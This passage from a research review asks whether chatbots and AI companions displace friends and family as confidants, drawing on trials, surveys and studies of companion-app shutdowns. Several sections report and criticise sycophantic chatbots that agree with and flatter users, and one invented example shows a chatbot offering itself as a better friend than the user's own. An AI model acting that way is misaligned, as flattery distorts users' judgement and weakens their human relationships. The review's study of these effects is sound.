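Mood and general well-being did not detectably change. The differences in social interactions and in time spent socialising both widened over the fortnight, so two weeks may have been too short to show the full effect. The result for social support is the most relevant to confidants. On a short scale, participants reported how many relatives and friends they heard from, could talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Few people gain new friends or relatives in two weeks, so the rise probably means that participants had been in touch with people they already knew, or felt more able to turn to them.

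### How far to trust the result

An effect of 0.10 SD is about one point on the UCLA scale. Zhao's team planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD. The reported significance level implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The range for the later figure of 0.16 SD is about 0.03 to 0.30. The two ranges overlap so much that there is no good reason to think the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

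The team also changed its analysis. It had planned to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, but the main results use every survey along the way, which makes small effects easier to detect. The researchers then ran a version of the planned analysis, adjusted for dropout, and got estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect but less so about whether it is real, because estimates from less data are less certain.

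Dropout also differed between the groups. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 86% finished, compared with 74% of those who gave it up for a day, probably because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. If the people with the busiest social lives left the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier, and the two-week break would look more helpful than it was. If the loneliest left, it would look less helpful. The researchers' adjustments made little difference, but they relied on what people had already reported about themselves.

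People also knew what they had given up, and every measure of their social lives came from their own answers. Two weeks after the break, the group that had abstained for a fortnight reported using AI much less than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so people may really have cut down. But they may also have come to see themselves as changed, and reported less AI use and less loneliness for that reason.

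Some of the study's weaknesses would make the effect look smaller than it is. About one in five of those who finished the two-week break used AI at some point during it, and the comparison group also went without AI for a day. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes people who would have refused, perhaps because they relied on it most. OpenAI helped to pay participants but had no say in the design or analysis, and it is unlikely to have wanted this result.

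When Zhao's team asked the people who had given up AI for two weeks to describe in their own words how their social interactions had changed, 42.3% described little or no change, 41.5% an improvement and 8.8% a mixed or negative change. The average effect of 0.10 SD may therefore combine a larger benefit for some people with none for many others.

### Losing the reason to ask

Because these people rarely confided in ChatGPT, the trial mainly tests whether AI can replace confidants by removing occasions to talk to them. This assumes that people often get in touch because they need something, that the conversation then often turns to how they are, and that AI now meets the need instead.

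The participants' answers support the first and third premises. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI. But only 7.7% mentioned turning to others in this way, while 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general and 9.2% credited free time or fewer distractions. The people who used AI most each day did not gain most from stopping, as they should have if AI had mainly been taking up time they would have spent with friends. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, which would make sense if people lose the habit of asking others over years. Early adopters may also differ from other people in ways the researchers didn't measure.

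Nobody has tested the second premise. The trial counted interactions without recording what people talked about, so a question about a spreadsheet counted the same as a long talk about a marriage. The rise in support hints that some of these contacts mattered. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that people who were more satisfied with their social lives after a week tended to be less lonely at the end, and that this satisfaction accounted for more of the effect than time spent socialising did. But they randomised only the break, and someone who feels less lonely for any reason may be more satisfied with their friends.

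Working time did not detectably change when AI was taken away. If practical AI had been freeing up time for friends, losing it should have lengthened the working day and left less time for them. There is little sign of that, at least for these users over two weeks, although participants may have got less done in the same hours.

A break from any absorbing habit might have produced similar results. Giving up Facebook for a month made people happier and more sociable in the 2018 experiment, and Zhao and colleagues cite a trial in which blocking mobile internet on phones improved attention, mental health and well-being. Their own participants became less lonely but showed no detectable gain in mood, which doesn't look much like the effect of a general break from screens. But the break was also unusual, so participants could easily start a conversation by saying "I'm not allowed to use ChatGPT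 for two weeks, can you look at this?", which stops working once the novelty has gone.

A third group could help settle this by giving up something equally useful, such as online maps. If those people also asked others for more help and felt less lonely, the benefit would come from losing a convenience and would not be specific to AI. That would still matter, because AI assistants are convenient for far more tasks than a map. But AI would then be the latest of many conveniences, such as the cookbook, that have given people less reason to contact their families.

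### When the company takes the AI away

Zhao's participants chose their break, knew when it would end and were paid for it, but users of companion apps have often lost them with no choice and little warning. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, changed or restricted an AI that people used for company. The reasons included safety or outside rules in half of the cases, and were commercial in many of the rest. Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, shut down after its maker failed to raise money.

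For 19 of these cases, Do's team analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to control for wider trends. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the second estimate is less certain. If 20 posts in a thousand had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 22 would afterwards. The rise in suicidal expression was much greater when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself.

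Loneliness rose more where the company offered users no practical help, such as a way to save their conversations. That extra loneliness then shrank by about 4% a day, and at that rate would have disappeared after about ten days. People might have turned to friends, but they might equally have found another app or stopped posting in a forum about an app that no longer existed. Do and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they tracked forums rather than individuals.

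Do and colleagues summarise a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, which found that people often described the app's closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another AI service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines the protests when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, explains why only some users did this. Those who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to one app grieved for it. Because the first group moved their conversations to Soulmate's competitors, their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do without any AI companion.

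How the relationship ends may also affect what people do next. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of several online communities of companion users, found that people who ended the relationship themselves had a greater sense of closure. Those who thought a change to the chatbot could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Someone who spends their evenings writing new instructions to restore a chatbot's old personality has no more time for friends than before. A user who decides to stop may be more ready to return to other people than one whose companion disappears overnight.

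None of these researchers measured whether users went back to other people. Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it closed, so researchers could have asked willing users how many people they had confided in that month, then asked them again three months after the closure. Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s would have suited such a study better, because the company limited them to two hours of chat a day before banning it. Researchers could have surveyed the same teenagers before the limit, during it and after the ban to find out whether they spent any of those two hours with friends instead.

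## How talking to AI changes what people expect of friends and family

Someone can see their friends as often as before and still enjoy them less. After months of confiding in a chatbot that replies at once and never changes the subject, a man may start to notice that his brother checks his phone while listening. The raised-standard argument is about where this could lead:

1. AI makes people feel understood with almost no effort.
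2. People come to judge friends and family against that experience.
3. Talking to friends and family then seems harder or less satisfying.
4. So people do it less.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of the argument. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) describes a graduate student who would have traded her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it behaved as though it cared. Turkle wondered whether human relationships "will just seem too hard". By 2023 she was hearing that people liked chatbot friends because they took the stress out of friendship. With a chatbot, she told the Harvard Gazette in *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), "there's no friction, no second-guessing, no ambivalence". She thinks people need that friction because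 they learn to understand each other by dealing with their differences.

According to MIT News, Turkle has said that artificial relationships could set unrealistic expectations for real ones, leading people to ask too much of each other. But the subtitle of her book *Alone Together*, excerpted by WBUR (2011), is "Why We Expect More From Technology and Less From Each Other". A wife who uses a chatbot might expect more of her husband and complain that he never listens, or expect less and stop telling him things without minding. Either way she confides in him less, but a survey of relationship satisfaction would probably detect only the complaint.

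### Understanding without effort

The first premise has good support, at least for short exchanges. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice, even when the researchers labelled AI advice as human or human advice as AI.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans, run to find out what sycophancy adds. The studies compared two versions of the same OpenAI model. One agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass removed any remaining affirming language.

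In the first study, people wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but wanted practical advice equally from both. In the second, people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one well above the neutral one on understanding and recognition, but no higher on practical advice. So sycophancy gives people more of what they say they want from friends, but participants in the second study weren't asked how well a friend would have done.

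Shi and colleagues found that people appreciate AI support more when they wanted it. In two of their three experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one of the two for five minutes. Among people who wanted an AI, those who got one were 1.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a person. People who wanted a person did not find the AI more empathic than a human partner. Yet according to an automated analysis, the chatbot's replies were equally empathic whether people had wanted an AI or a person.

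The argument that AI raises people's expectations of friends and family fits some people better than others. Those who chose AI thought people were far more judgmental than AI, but didn't think AI was much more supportive. So they may already have found it hard to talk to friends before they used a chatbot.

### Talking to a friend afterwards

The third study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a chatbot makes friends seem harder to talk to. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name the person they would normally consult about it. Participants then talked to one of the two chatbots and said how they expected a talk with that person to go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that making the person understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough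 (0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

Only the first of these results supports the raised-standard argument. The feeling of having talked enough leads to substitution in a different way. The chatbot meets the need to talk, so substitution would occur even if people thought as highly of their friends as ever. This effect was also the larger one.

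Nobody in the study went on to have the conversation they were asked about, so the study did not test whether their expectations were accurate. Someone who expects a difficult conversation with their sister may find that she understands at once. But even a mistaken expectation can do harm if it stops them from calling her.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether such effects build up by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

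| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic chatbot | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | Little different | −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with others | Little different | −0.03 | No |

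The drop in satisfaction is about the same as if one person in five had answered one point lower. Close friends and family remained slightly ahead as a source of advice. People also still felt a little more understood by other people than by the sycophantic chatbot, but the gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this narrower gap made people less satisfied with their social lives. It statistically accounted for 41% of the effect, while feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect on its own. This is the best available evidence for the second premise, that people judge others against AI, but it is weak. The gap partly measures how understood people feel by others, and people who feel understood by their friends are likely to enjoy their company more regardless of any chatbot. The researchers also randomized only the chatbot,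 so the link between the gap and satisfaction is correlational.

The advice itself could be another explanation. The researchers chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused than the other chatbots', and its users reported stronger intentions to follow the advice they got. Someone who refuses to help a friend move house because a chatbot approved may have a worse month with that friend, even if their standards haven't risen.

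Sycophantic chatbots can affect how people handle quarrels. The Stanford study in *Science* that found chatbots more affirming than people also included experiments on personal conflicts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that a single interaction with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These findings are compatible, since someone can understand why their sister is angry and still feel no need to apologise.

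### The missing comparison with no AI

Both groups spent three weeks discussing their problems with a chatbot, so comparing them can show the effect of flattery but not the effect of using AI. The neutral chatbot could have helped people see a friend's side of an argument and enjoy the friendship more. In that case, some of the 0.19-point difference would reflect this benefit rather than harm from the sycophantic chatbot.

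The paper's main finding is that sycophantic AI leaves people less satisfied with their social lives than neutral AI does, not that AI leaves them less satisfied than they would have been without it. A comparison with the no-AI group could have tested the second claim, but that group took only the first and last surveys, while the results on advice and social satisfaction come from weekly surveys. The paper's main text reports no outcomes for the no-AI group.

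Companies can act on the narrower finding, but users may not welcome the change. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

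After the five-minute conversations in Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants said whom they would rather talk to about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that getting one kind of support makes people more likely to choose it again.

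Most of the 25-point gap came from changed preferences among the people who talked to a person, so it is less of a warning about AI than it looks. Shi and colleagues report how many participants wanted each kind of partner beforehand, so we can work out how much each group's preferences changed.

| Conversation with | Wanted an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 68% | 70.1% |
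| A person | 62% | 45.5% |

Talking with a stranger for five minutes reduced participants' overall preference for AI by about 17 points, while five minutes with an AI barely changed it. This may be partly because people turned out to be less judgmental than participants had feared. Participants raised their ratings of how nonjudgmental their partner was by 1.23 points out of seven after talking to a person, and by 0.52 after talking to an AI.

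This suggests a different worry from the raised-standard argument. Someone who takes every embarrassing problem to a chatbot may never find out that people would have been kinder than expected, and so may stay afraid of confiding in them even though their standards haven't changed.

However, people who wanted to talk to a person and got to felt less supported than they had expected. The researchers excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, which removed 124 people from the human condition and 45 from the AI condition, so the remaining human partners were the more talkative ones.

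A more basic limit is that every human partner was an anonymous stranger on the internet. If someone prefers AI to a stranger, that is weak evidence that they would prefer it to their best friend. In an earlier study that Shi and colleagues cite, people rated AI as more empathetic than humans but still tended to choose a human.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues' longer-term result comes from the same 981 participants as the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang's team, so it is another outcome of that trial, not independent support for its findings. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, and the question did not limit "human" to strangers.

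| Daily topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because the researchers randomly assigned the topics, the results are fairly good evidence that discussing personal matters with AI, rather than just using it, makes people more willing to do so again and less inclined to choose a human. Even among people assigned personal topics, far more chose a human than AI at the end.

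The table shows that the personal group liked the idea of confiding in AI much more than the impersonal group did before the month began, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the requirements for the final analysis, and those who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. The analysis adjusted for people's initial preferences for AI, but it can't show how the people who left would have changed.

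Within the trial, participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is consistent with sycophancy making people prefer AI, but people who brought it more troubles would also have received more validation. People may not keep feeling more understood over time. Ibrahim's participants felt increasingly understood over three weeks, while those in Kirk's month-long trial felt less and less understood, though half of them were discussing politics.

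### Standards in romance

If AI raises standards anywhere, it should be among people with AI partners, who often spend hours a day with them. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun such relationships as young adults. One man described Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, as "the perfect model" and said that comparing people with it drew his attention to their bad qualities. Another, who had created his own companion, found that he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", which closely matches the second premise.

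One woman's account is closer to Turkle's other prediction. She felt she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI companion and thought she could accept a marriage without love if her family arranged one. She had lowered her expectations of a husband because she no longer needed him for romance.

But some people had good reason to expect more. One woman's former boyfriend never listened to her, and after using an AI companion she decided to look for someone who would. A man whose girlfriend had objected to him talking to anyone else was surprised when his AI companion encouraged him to talk to other people. For these two, a higher standard might mean fewer bad relationships, and a drop in satisfaction with a partner could be the first sign of that change.

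AI relationships also changed what people expected of themselves. One woman treated hers as a "trial run" before college and said it gave her the confidence to make friends. Another became more patient when people lashed out at her, but found it harder to comfort them because she had grown used to receiving validation without having to give any. That difficulty may be more serious than expecting more of friends, since it would make her a worse confidant.

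Higher expectations of people don't always last once users know the AI well. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women with an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes an "ideal partner effect", in which the AI's constant attention raised the women's standards for men and made dating a lower priority. But the AI also forgot who they were, and some women came to treat it as a useful tool instead of a genuine connection.

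Friends may be easier to replace than partners. Some participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) were more inclined to see AI as a replacement for friends, who can be slow to reply or lack empathy. One participant with both a human and an AI partner got more companionship from the human and "a sense of love" from the AI. Ibrahim's finding that sycophancy had larger effects for friends and relatives than for partners also suggests that friends are easier to replace.

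Everyone interviewed had chosen an AI partner, and some were lonely or unhappy in love beforehand. The interviews show that people do compare humans with AI, but not how common this is or whether the AI caused the dissatisfaction.

### From preference to behaviour

Experiments have shown that AI can change whom people say they would turn to, and that sycophancy makes them expect talking with a friend to take more effort. The evidence that they then talk to their friends less is much weaker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behavior. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships, though the other posters had not been asked about this.

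Ibrahim's trial is the best test so far, and it found no difference in time spent with others. But with roughly 340 people in each group, it could have missed a drop of about 0.15 SD, which is how much daily social interactions rose in Zhao's study when people gave up AI for two weeks. The trial also lasted only three weeks, a short time for a friendship to fade. The French experiment did find that people spent less time with friends and family, but it can't show that higher standards were the cause.

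Measuring time spent with friends would also miss the change if a woman spent every Friday evening with the same three friends but told them less and less about her marriage because she found it easier to tell a chatbot. Her friends might think things at home had improved.

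## People with few or no confidants

Defenders of AI companions often have in mind people who have no friends to confide in, rather than people who might confide in their friends less because they talk to a chatbot. The compensation hypothesis, which comes from the debate over the internet's social effects, suggests that people without confidants could use AI to make up for some of the support they lack.

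1. Some people have nobody to confide in.
2. AI cannot replace conversations with people that they were not having.
3. Someone without a listener gains more from getting one than someone who already has several.
4. So for people with nobody, AI is an addition, and they gain the most from it.

In the short term, AI cannot replace conversations that people without confidants were not having. This may not hold over longer periods, because someone with no confidant in September may have one by spring. Most research has instead examined what people gain from AI, by comparing users who have many human ties with users who have few.

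### Character.AI users with small networks

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, about 240 of whom also shared their chats. Participants said how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Scores ran from 2, for nobody, to 12, and averaged 5.7, so most participants had someone to talk to.

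People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. About 12% of all participants did so, and the share was about 3 percentage points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller. People with smaller networks were also a little more willing to confide in the chatbots.

The companionship users had lower well-being than the rest, on a measure that combined six questions on topics such as loneliness, life satisfaction and belonging. The gap was 0.48 points when the researchers compared people who used chatbots equally intensively, and 0.22 points when they compared people with equally large networks instead. A network 1 SD larger was associated with well-being about 0.5 points higher.

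Companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots had even lower well-being, while among other users, confiding was associated with slightly higher well-being. The researchers no longer detected this difference when they identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most, 61% were about emotional distress and 18% were about suicidal thoughts. People with suicidal thoughts have low well-being and something serious to confide, so confiding may not have made them feel worse.

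Stanford HAI's announcement *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks. The researchers' own preprint doesn't support this, because the well-being gap between companionship users and others did not detectably depend on network size. But the estimate is imprecise. If the average gap is 0.22 points, the gap for someone with a network 1 SD below average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50 points.

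More intense chatbot use, for any purpose, was associated with higher well-being. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of intensity was associated with about 0.36 points more well-being among people whose networks were 1 SD smaller than average, and 0.14 points more among those whose networks were 1 SD larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of human ties, but the results also fit the compensation argument, because people with fewer ties appear to gain more from heavy use. Both interpretations are uncertain because the intensity scale includes feeling emotionally connected to chatbots, and cheerful people may give positive answers to both sets of questions.

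### How a helpful chatbot can look harmful

Zhang's team surveyed everyone once, so its results may reflect unhappy people seeking out AI. In an invented example, 100 happy people have a well-being of 5 and 100 unhappy people have a well-being of 3. Ten of the happy people and 30 of the unhappy ones start using a chatbot for company, and it makes each of them 0.3 points happier. A survey taken afterward would still find lower average well-being among users (3.8) than among non-users (about 4.1).

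$$\text{users: } \frac{10 \times 5 + 30 \times 3}{40} + 0.3 = 3.8 \qquad \text{others: } \frac{90 \times 5 + 70 \times 3}{160} \approx 4.1$$

If people who turn to a chatbot for company start out 0.6 points lower in well-being than those who don't, and the chatbot raises each user's well-being by 0.3 points, a survey would still find users 0.3 points worse off than non-users. Adjusting for age or network size removes this error only if those factors explain why unhappy people choose a chatbot for company. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice but still could not establish whether lower well-being came before chatbot use or after it.

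Zhang's participants had also all used Character.AI for over a month, with at least three characters. The study therefore compares users with other users and includes nobody who tried a companion, felt better and left. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while the size of people's social networks was one of the factors associated with it.

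### Lonely people in Japan

A much larger study, which did include people who don't use AI, found a more favourable pattern. Atsushi Nakagomi of Chiba University and colleagues analysed an online survey of 14,721 Japanese adults, about 290 of whom used companion apps. According to the university's Japanese-language release, *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026), companion users rated their happiness and life satisfaction roughly a quarter of a point higher than non-users on a scale from 0 to 10, and their sense of purpose nearly half a point higher. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching and summarising did not clearly differ from non-users.

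The link between companion apps and well-being was strongest among the loneliest people, as the compensation argument predicts. It was also stronger among people with a moderate number of ties to friends than among those with very few or very many. Family ties made little difference. The people who seemed to benefit most were lonely but already had some friends, although the argument was supposed to apply best to people with none.

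Splitting 290 users by loneliness and friendship leaves small groups, so the peak in the middle may be due to chance. The survey counted only companion apps, so it may have misclassified people who confided in ChatGPT. It also has the same selection problem as Zhang's survey, but in the opposite direction, because lonely people who try a companion app may be more hopeful than lonely people who don't.

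In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) cite the Japanese result as a reason to expect lonely people to respond more strongly to AI, and they look for a harmful response. Among 666 Chinese users, those who felt that AI met their needs for connection, freedom and competence were more dependent on it, and this link was stronger in lonelier people. But among the 583 who mostly used one of five named companion apps, loneliness made no detectable difference to this link.

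In Japan, general-purpose assistants may be associated with less favourable outcomes than companion apps. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, linked asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice to greater loneliness and, through it, lower well-being.

### Older and younger people in China

The evidence that most clearly fits the compensation argument comes from older people. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 had recently used AI for company or to share their feelings. They measured loneliness on the three-question UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, and asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to or ask for help.

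| Human ties | Loneliness of AI companionship users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Few (lower quartile) | 1.6 points lower |
| Typical (median) | 1.1 points lower |
| Many (upper quartile) | 0.7 points lower |

These gaps are suspiciously large. On the same scale, a month of friendly phone calls in the Texas trial lowered loneliness by about 1.1 points more than no calls did. Chatbots probably don't help isolated people more than regular calls from a person, so the gaps are likely to come partly from differences between people who take up AI and people who don't. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education, health and confidence with smartphones, but could not adjust for earlier loneliness. They also recruited at health centres and community activities, which people who rarely leave home seldom attend.

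The users who depended more on AI were lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point scale of dependence, which included feeling unsettled when the app was unavailable, was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher. Lonely people may come to depend on AI, or depending on it may make people lonelier.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found the opposite pattern in 1,200 students aged 17 to 24, followed for a term. Feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness eight weeks later among students who had felt well supported by family and friends at the start, but not detectably among those with little human support. The study recruited whole classes without recording who was in which class, so its results are probably less certain than they look.

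In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) surveyed 843 users of companion AI aged 18 to 29 and also found that heavier users tended to be lonelier. Participants' belief that AI had replaced some of their time with others accounted for about a third of this association. However, this belief correlated only weakly (−0.19) with how often participants said they saw friends and family.

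The studies differ in too many ways for age alone to explain their results. But a 19-year-old student and a 75-year-old widow with equally few friends have very different chances of making more, and network size doesn't measure those chances.

### Two lonely people

Suppose two people both score 55 on the full UCLA Loneliness Scale and have nobody to confide in. One is a woman who has just moved to a new city, and the other is a man whose illness will keep him at home for the rest of his life. Both start talking to the same chatbot every evening, and it lowers their scores by 3 points for as long as they have no friend. These numbers are invented, and most trials give little reason to expect even that much lasting relief.

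Without the chatbot, the woman has a 5% chance each week of making a close friend, which would lower her score to 40. On average that takes 20 weeks. With the chatbot, she feels a little less need to accept a colleague's invitation to dinner, and her weekly chance falls to 3%, so it takes about 33 weeks. Her total loneliness before she makes a friend, counted as points above 40 in each week, is then

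$$\text{without AI: } 20 \times 15 = 300 \qquad \text{with AI: } 33.3 \times 12 \approx 400$$

She feels better every evening but is worse off overall. The man has almost no chance of making a close friend either way, so he is simply 3 points less lonely every week, which adds up to about 156 points over a year.

The outcome for the woman depends on how the chatbot changes her weekly chance of making a friend. If that chance fell only to 4%, she would break even, because 25 weeks at 12 points also makes 300. If she used the chatbot to rehearse conversations and her chance rose to 6%, she would be less lonely in the meantime and make a friend sooner.

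In a survey taken that autumn, the two would have the same loneliness score, no confidants and the same app, so a researcher would put them in the same group. The average effect for that group might be close to zero even if the chatbot was delaying her recovery and helping him.

### Teenagers

Teenagers without a confidant are usually closer to the woman's position, since most will meet many new people within a few years. Teenagers also use AI for personal matters more than most adults do. In a Japanese government survey of generative AI users, 52.4% of teenage girls said they consulted it about their worries, the highest share of any group, according to Bernama's *Half Of Teenage Girls In Japan Use AI For Advice* (2026). In the American survey that De Freitas cites, 12% of teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

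A teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of friends could miss out on practice at confiding and listening. People learn to confide partly by making mistakes, such as telling a secret to someone who repeats it, and they learn to listen when a friend confides in return. A chatbot is safer to tell a secret to because it won't repeat it to classmates, but for the same reason a teenager learns little from it about whom to trust.

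This argument has little direct evidence behind it, because the surveys above included almost nobody under 18. The closest evidence is from the vocational students, who tended to be more anxious about social situations after they had felt more supported by AI. But a year is a long time for a lonely 15-year-old to wait, and for a teenager who is thinking of suicide and would otherwise tell nobody, whether the chatbot gives a safe answer matters much more than the loss of practice. The case for AI is therefore stronger in a crisis than for nightly use.

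### Isolated older people

Older people who are losing friends to illness and death often have fewer people to confide in, and some would readily confide in AI. In a Japanese survey reported in The Star's *Almost half of elderly women prefer AI for advice* (2026), 47.8% of women in their 60s and 70s said they would rather take relationship problems to AI than to a human, compared with 25.2% of men the same age. Some of these women may have confidants but prefer AI because those confidants are part of the problem.

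Researchers were testing robots as company for older people long before ChatGPT. In a 2008 trial by Marian Banks and colleagues, 38 residents of long-term care homes received weekly visits from a living dog, weekly visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, or no visits. Both the dog and the robot reduced loneliness compared with no visits, and by about the same amount. In 2013 Hayley Robinson and colleagues reported a 12-week trial with 40 care home residents in New Zealand. Sessions with Paro, a robot seal, reduced loneliness compared with the home's usual activities. Residents also talked to each other about the seal.

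The evidence for people living in their own homes is weaker. In a 2021 study, Valerie Jones and colleagues gave Amazon Echo smart speakers to 16 people aged 75 or over who lived alone. They felt less lonely after four weeks, but the study had no comparison group. New York State has given hundreds of older residents a talking desktop robot called ElliQ, and in 2023 its Office for the Aging announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". That figure came from users' own reports, again without a comparison group, and some users might have felt less lonely after months of regular attention from the programme even without the robot.

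Some devices also connect people to each other. In a four-week trial with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo, a small robot reminded participants of daily tasks and relayed conversations with relatives and human operators. Any drop in loneliness from using such a robot could therefore come from talking with other people.

Even a housebound man may have some human contact to lose, such as a daughter who rings on Sundays or a volunteer who visits. If his daughter believes that the robot keeps him company, she may ring less often, and a charity may decide that he no longer needs a visitor. A charity choosing how to help him should also compare the robot with other options, such as phone calls like those in Texas, because a robot that is better than no company may still be the wrong choice.

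## Design choices that send users back to people

A chatbot can keep some people from their friends and help others call them, depending partly on how the company builds it. Companies can change what a chatbot says, refer users to other help, limit how long they chat, or help them talk to people they know. None of this needs new technology. It is less certain that these changes lead to more contact with people, or that a company that earns money from chatting would want them to.

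### What the chatbot says

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his best friend has cancelled dinner for the third time and that he is done with the friendship. It might answer, "You deserve better than that. I'm always here, and I'd never cancel on you." The man types for another forty minutes, feels better, and doesn't answer his friend's apology.

Another chatbot answers, "Three times in a row hurts. Has he told you what's going on?" The man says the friend's father is ill. The chatbot asks whether anyone else knows how upset he is, and he admits that nobody does. It suggests that he ring his friend after work tomorrow, ask about the father and then say he misses their dinners. It offers to help him work out how to begin.

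The replies were about equally kind, but the first chatbot immediately sided with the man and offered itself as a better friend. The second avoided both sycophancy and relationship-seeking. It asked who else knew and so learned whether he had told anyone, which a chatbot can't find out any other way. It also suggested a particular call at a particular time.

That last detail probably matters. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that people who planned when, where and how to do something were much more likely to do it than people who only intended to (0.65 SD). Those tests mostly concerned goals such as exercise or study, but the little evidence on chatbots is consistent with their results. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted if their chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer. The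 Flourish app, which proposes activities such as having a meaningful conversation, also slightly reduced students' loneliness.

There is less evidence that removing flattery and warmth from chatbots increases contact with other people. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot left people more satisfied with their social lives than the sycophantic one did, but they spent no more time with others. Kirk's colder chatbots had no detectable effect on social health. Removing flattery and warmth may therefore spare people some harm without increasing their contact with others.

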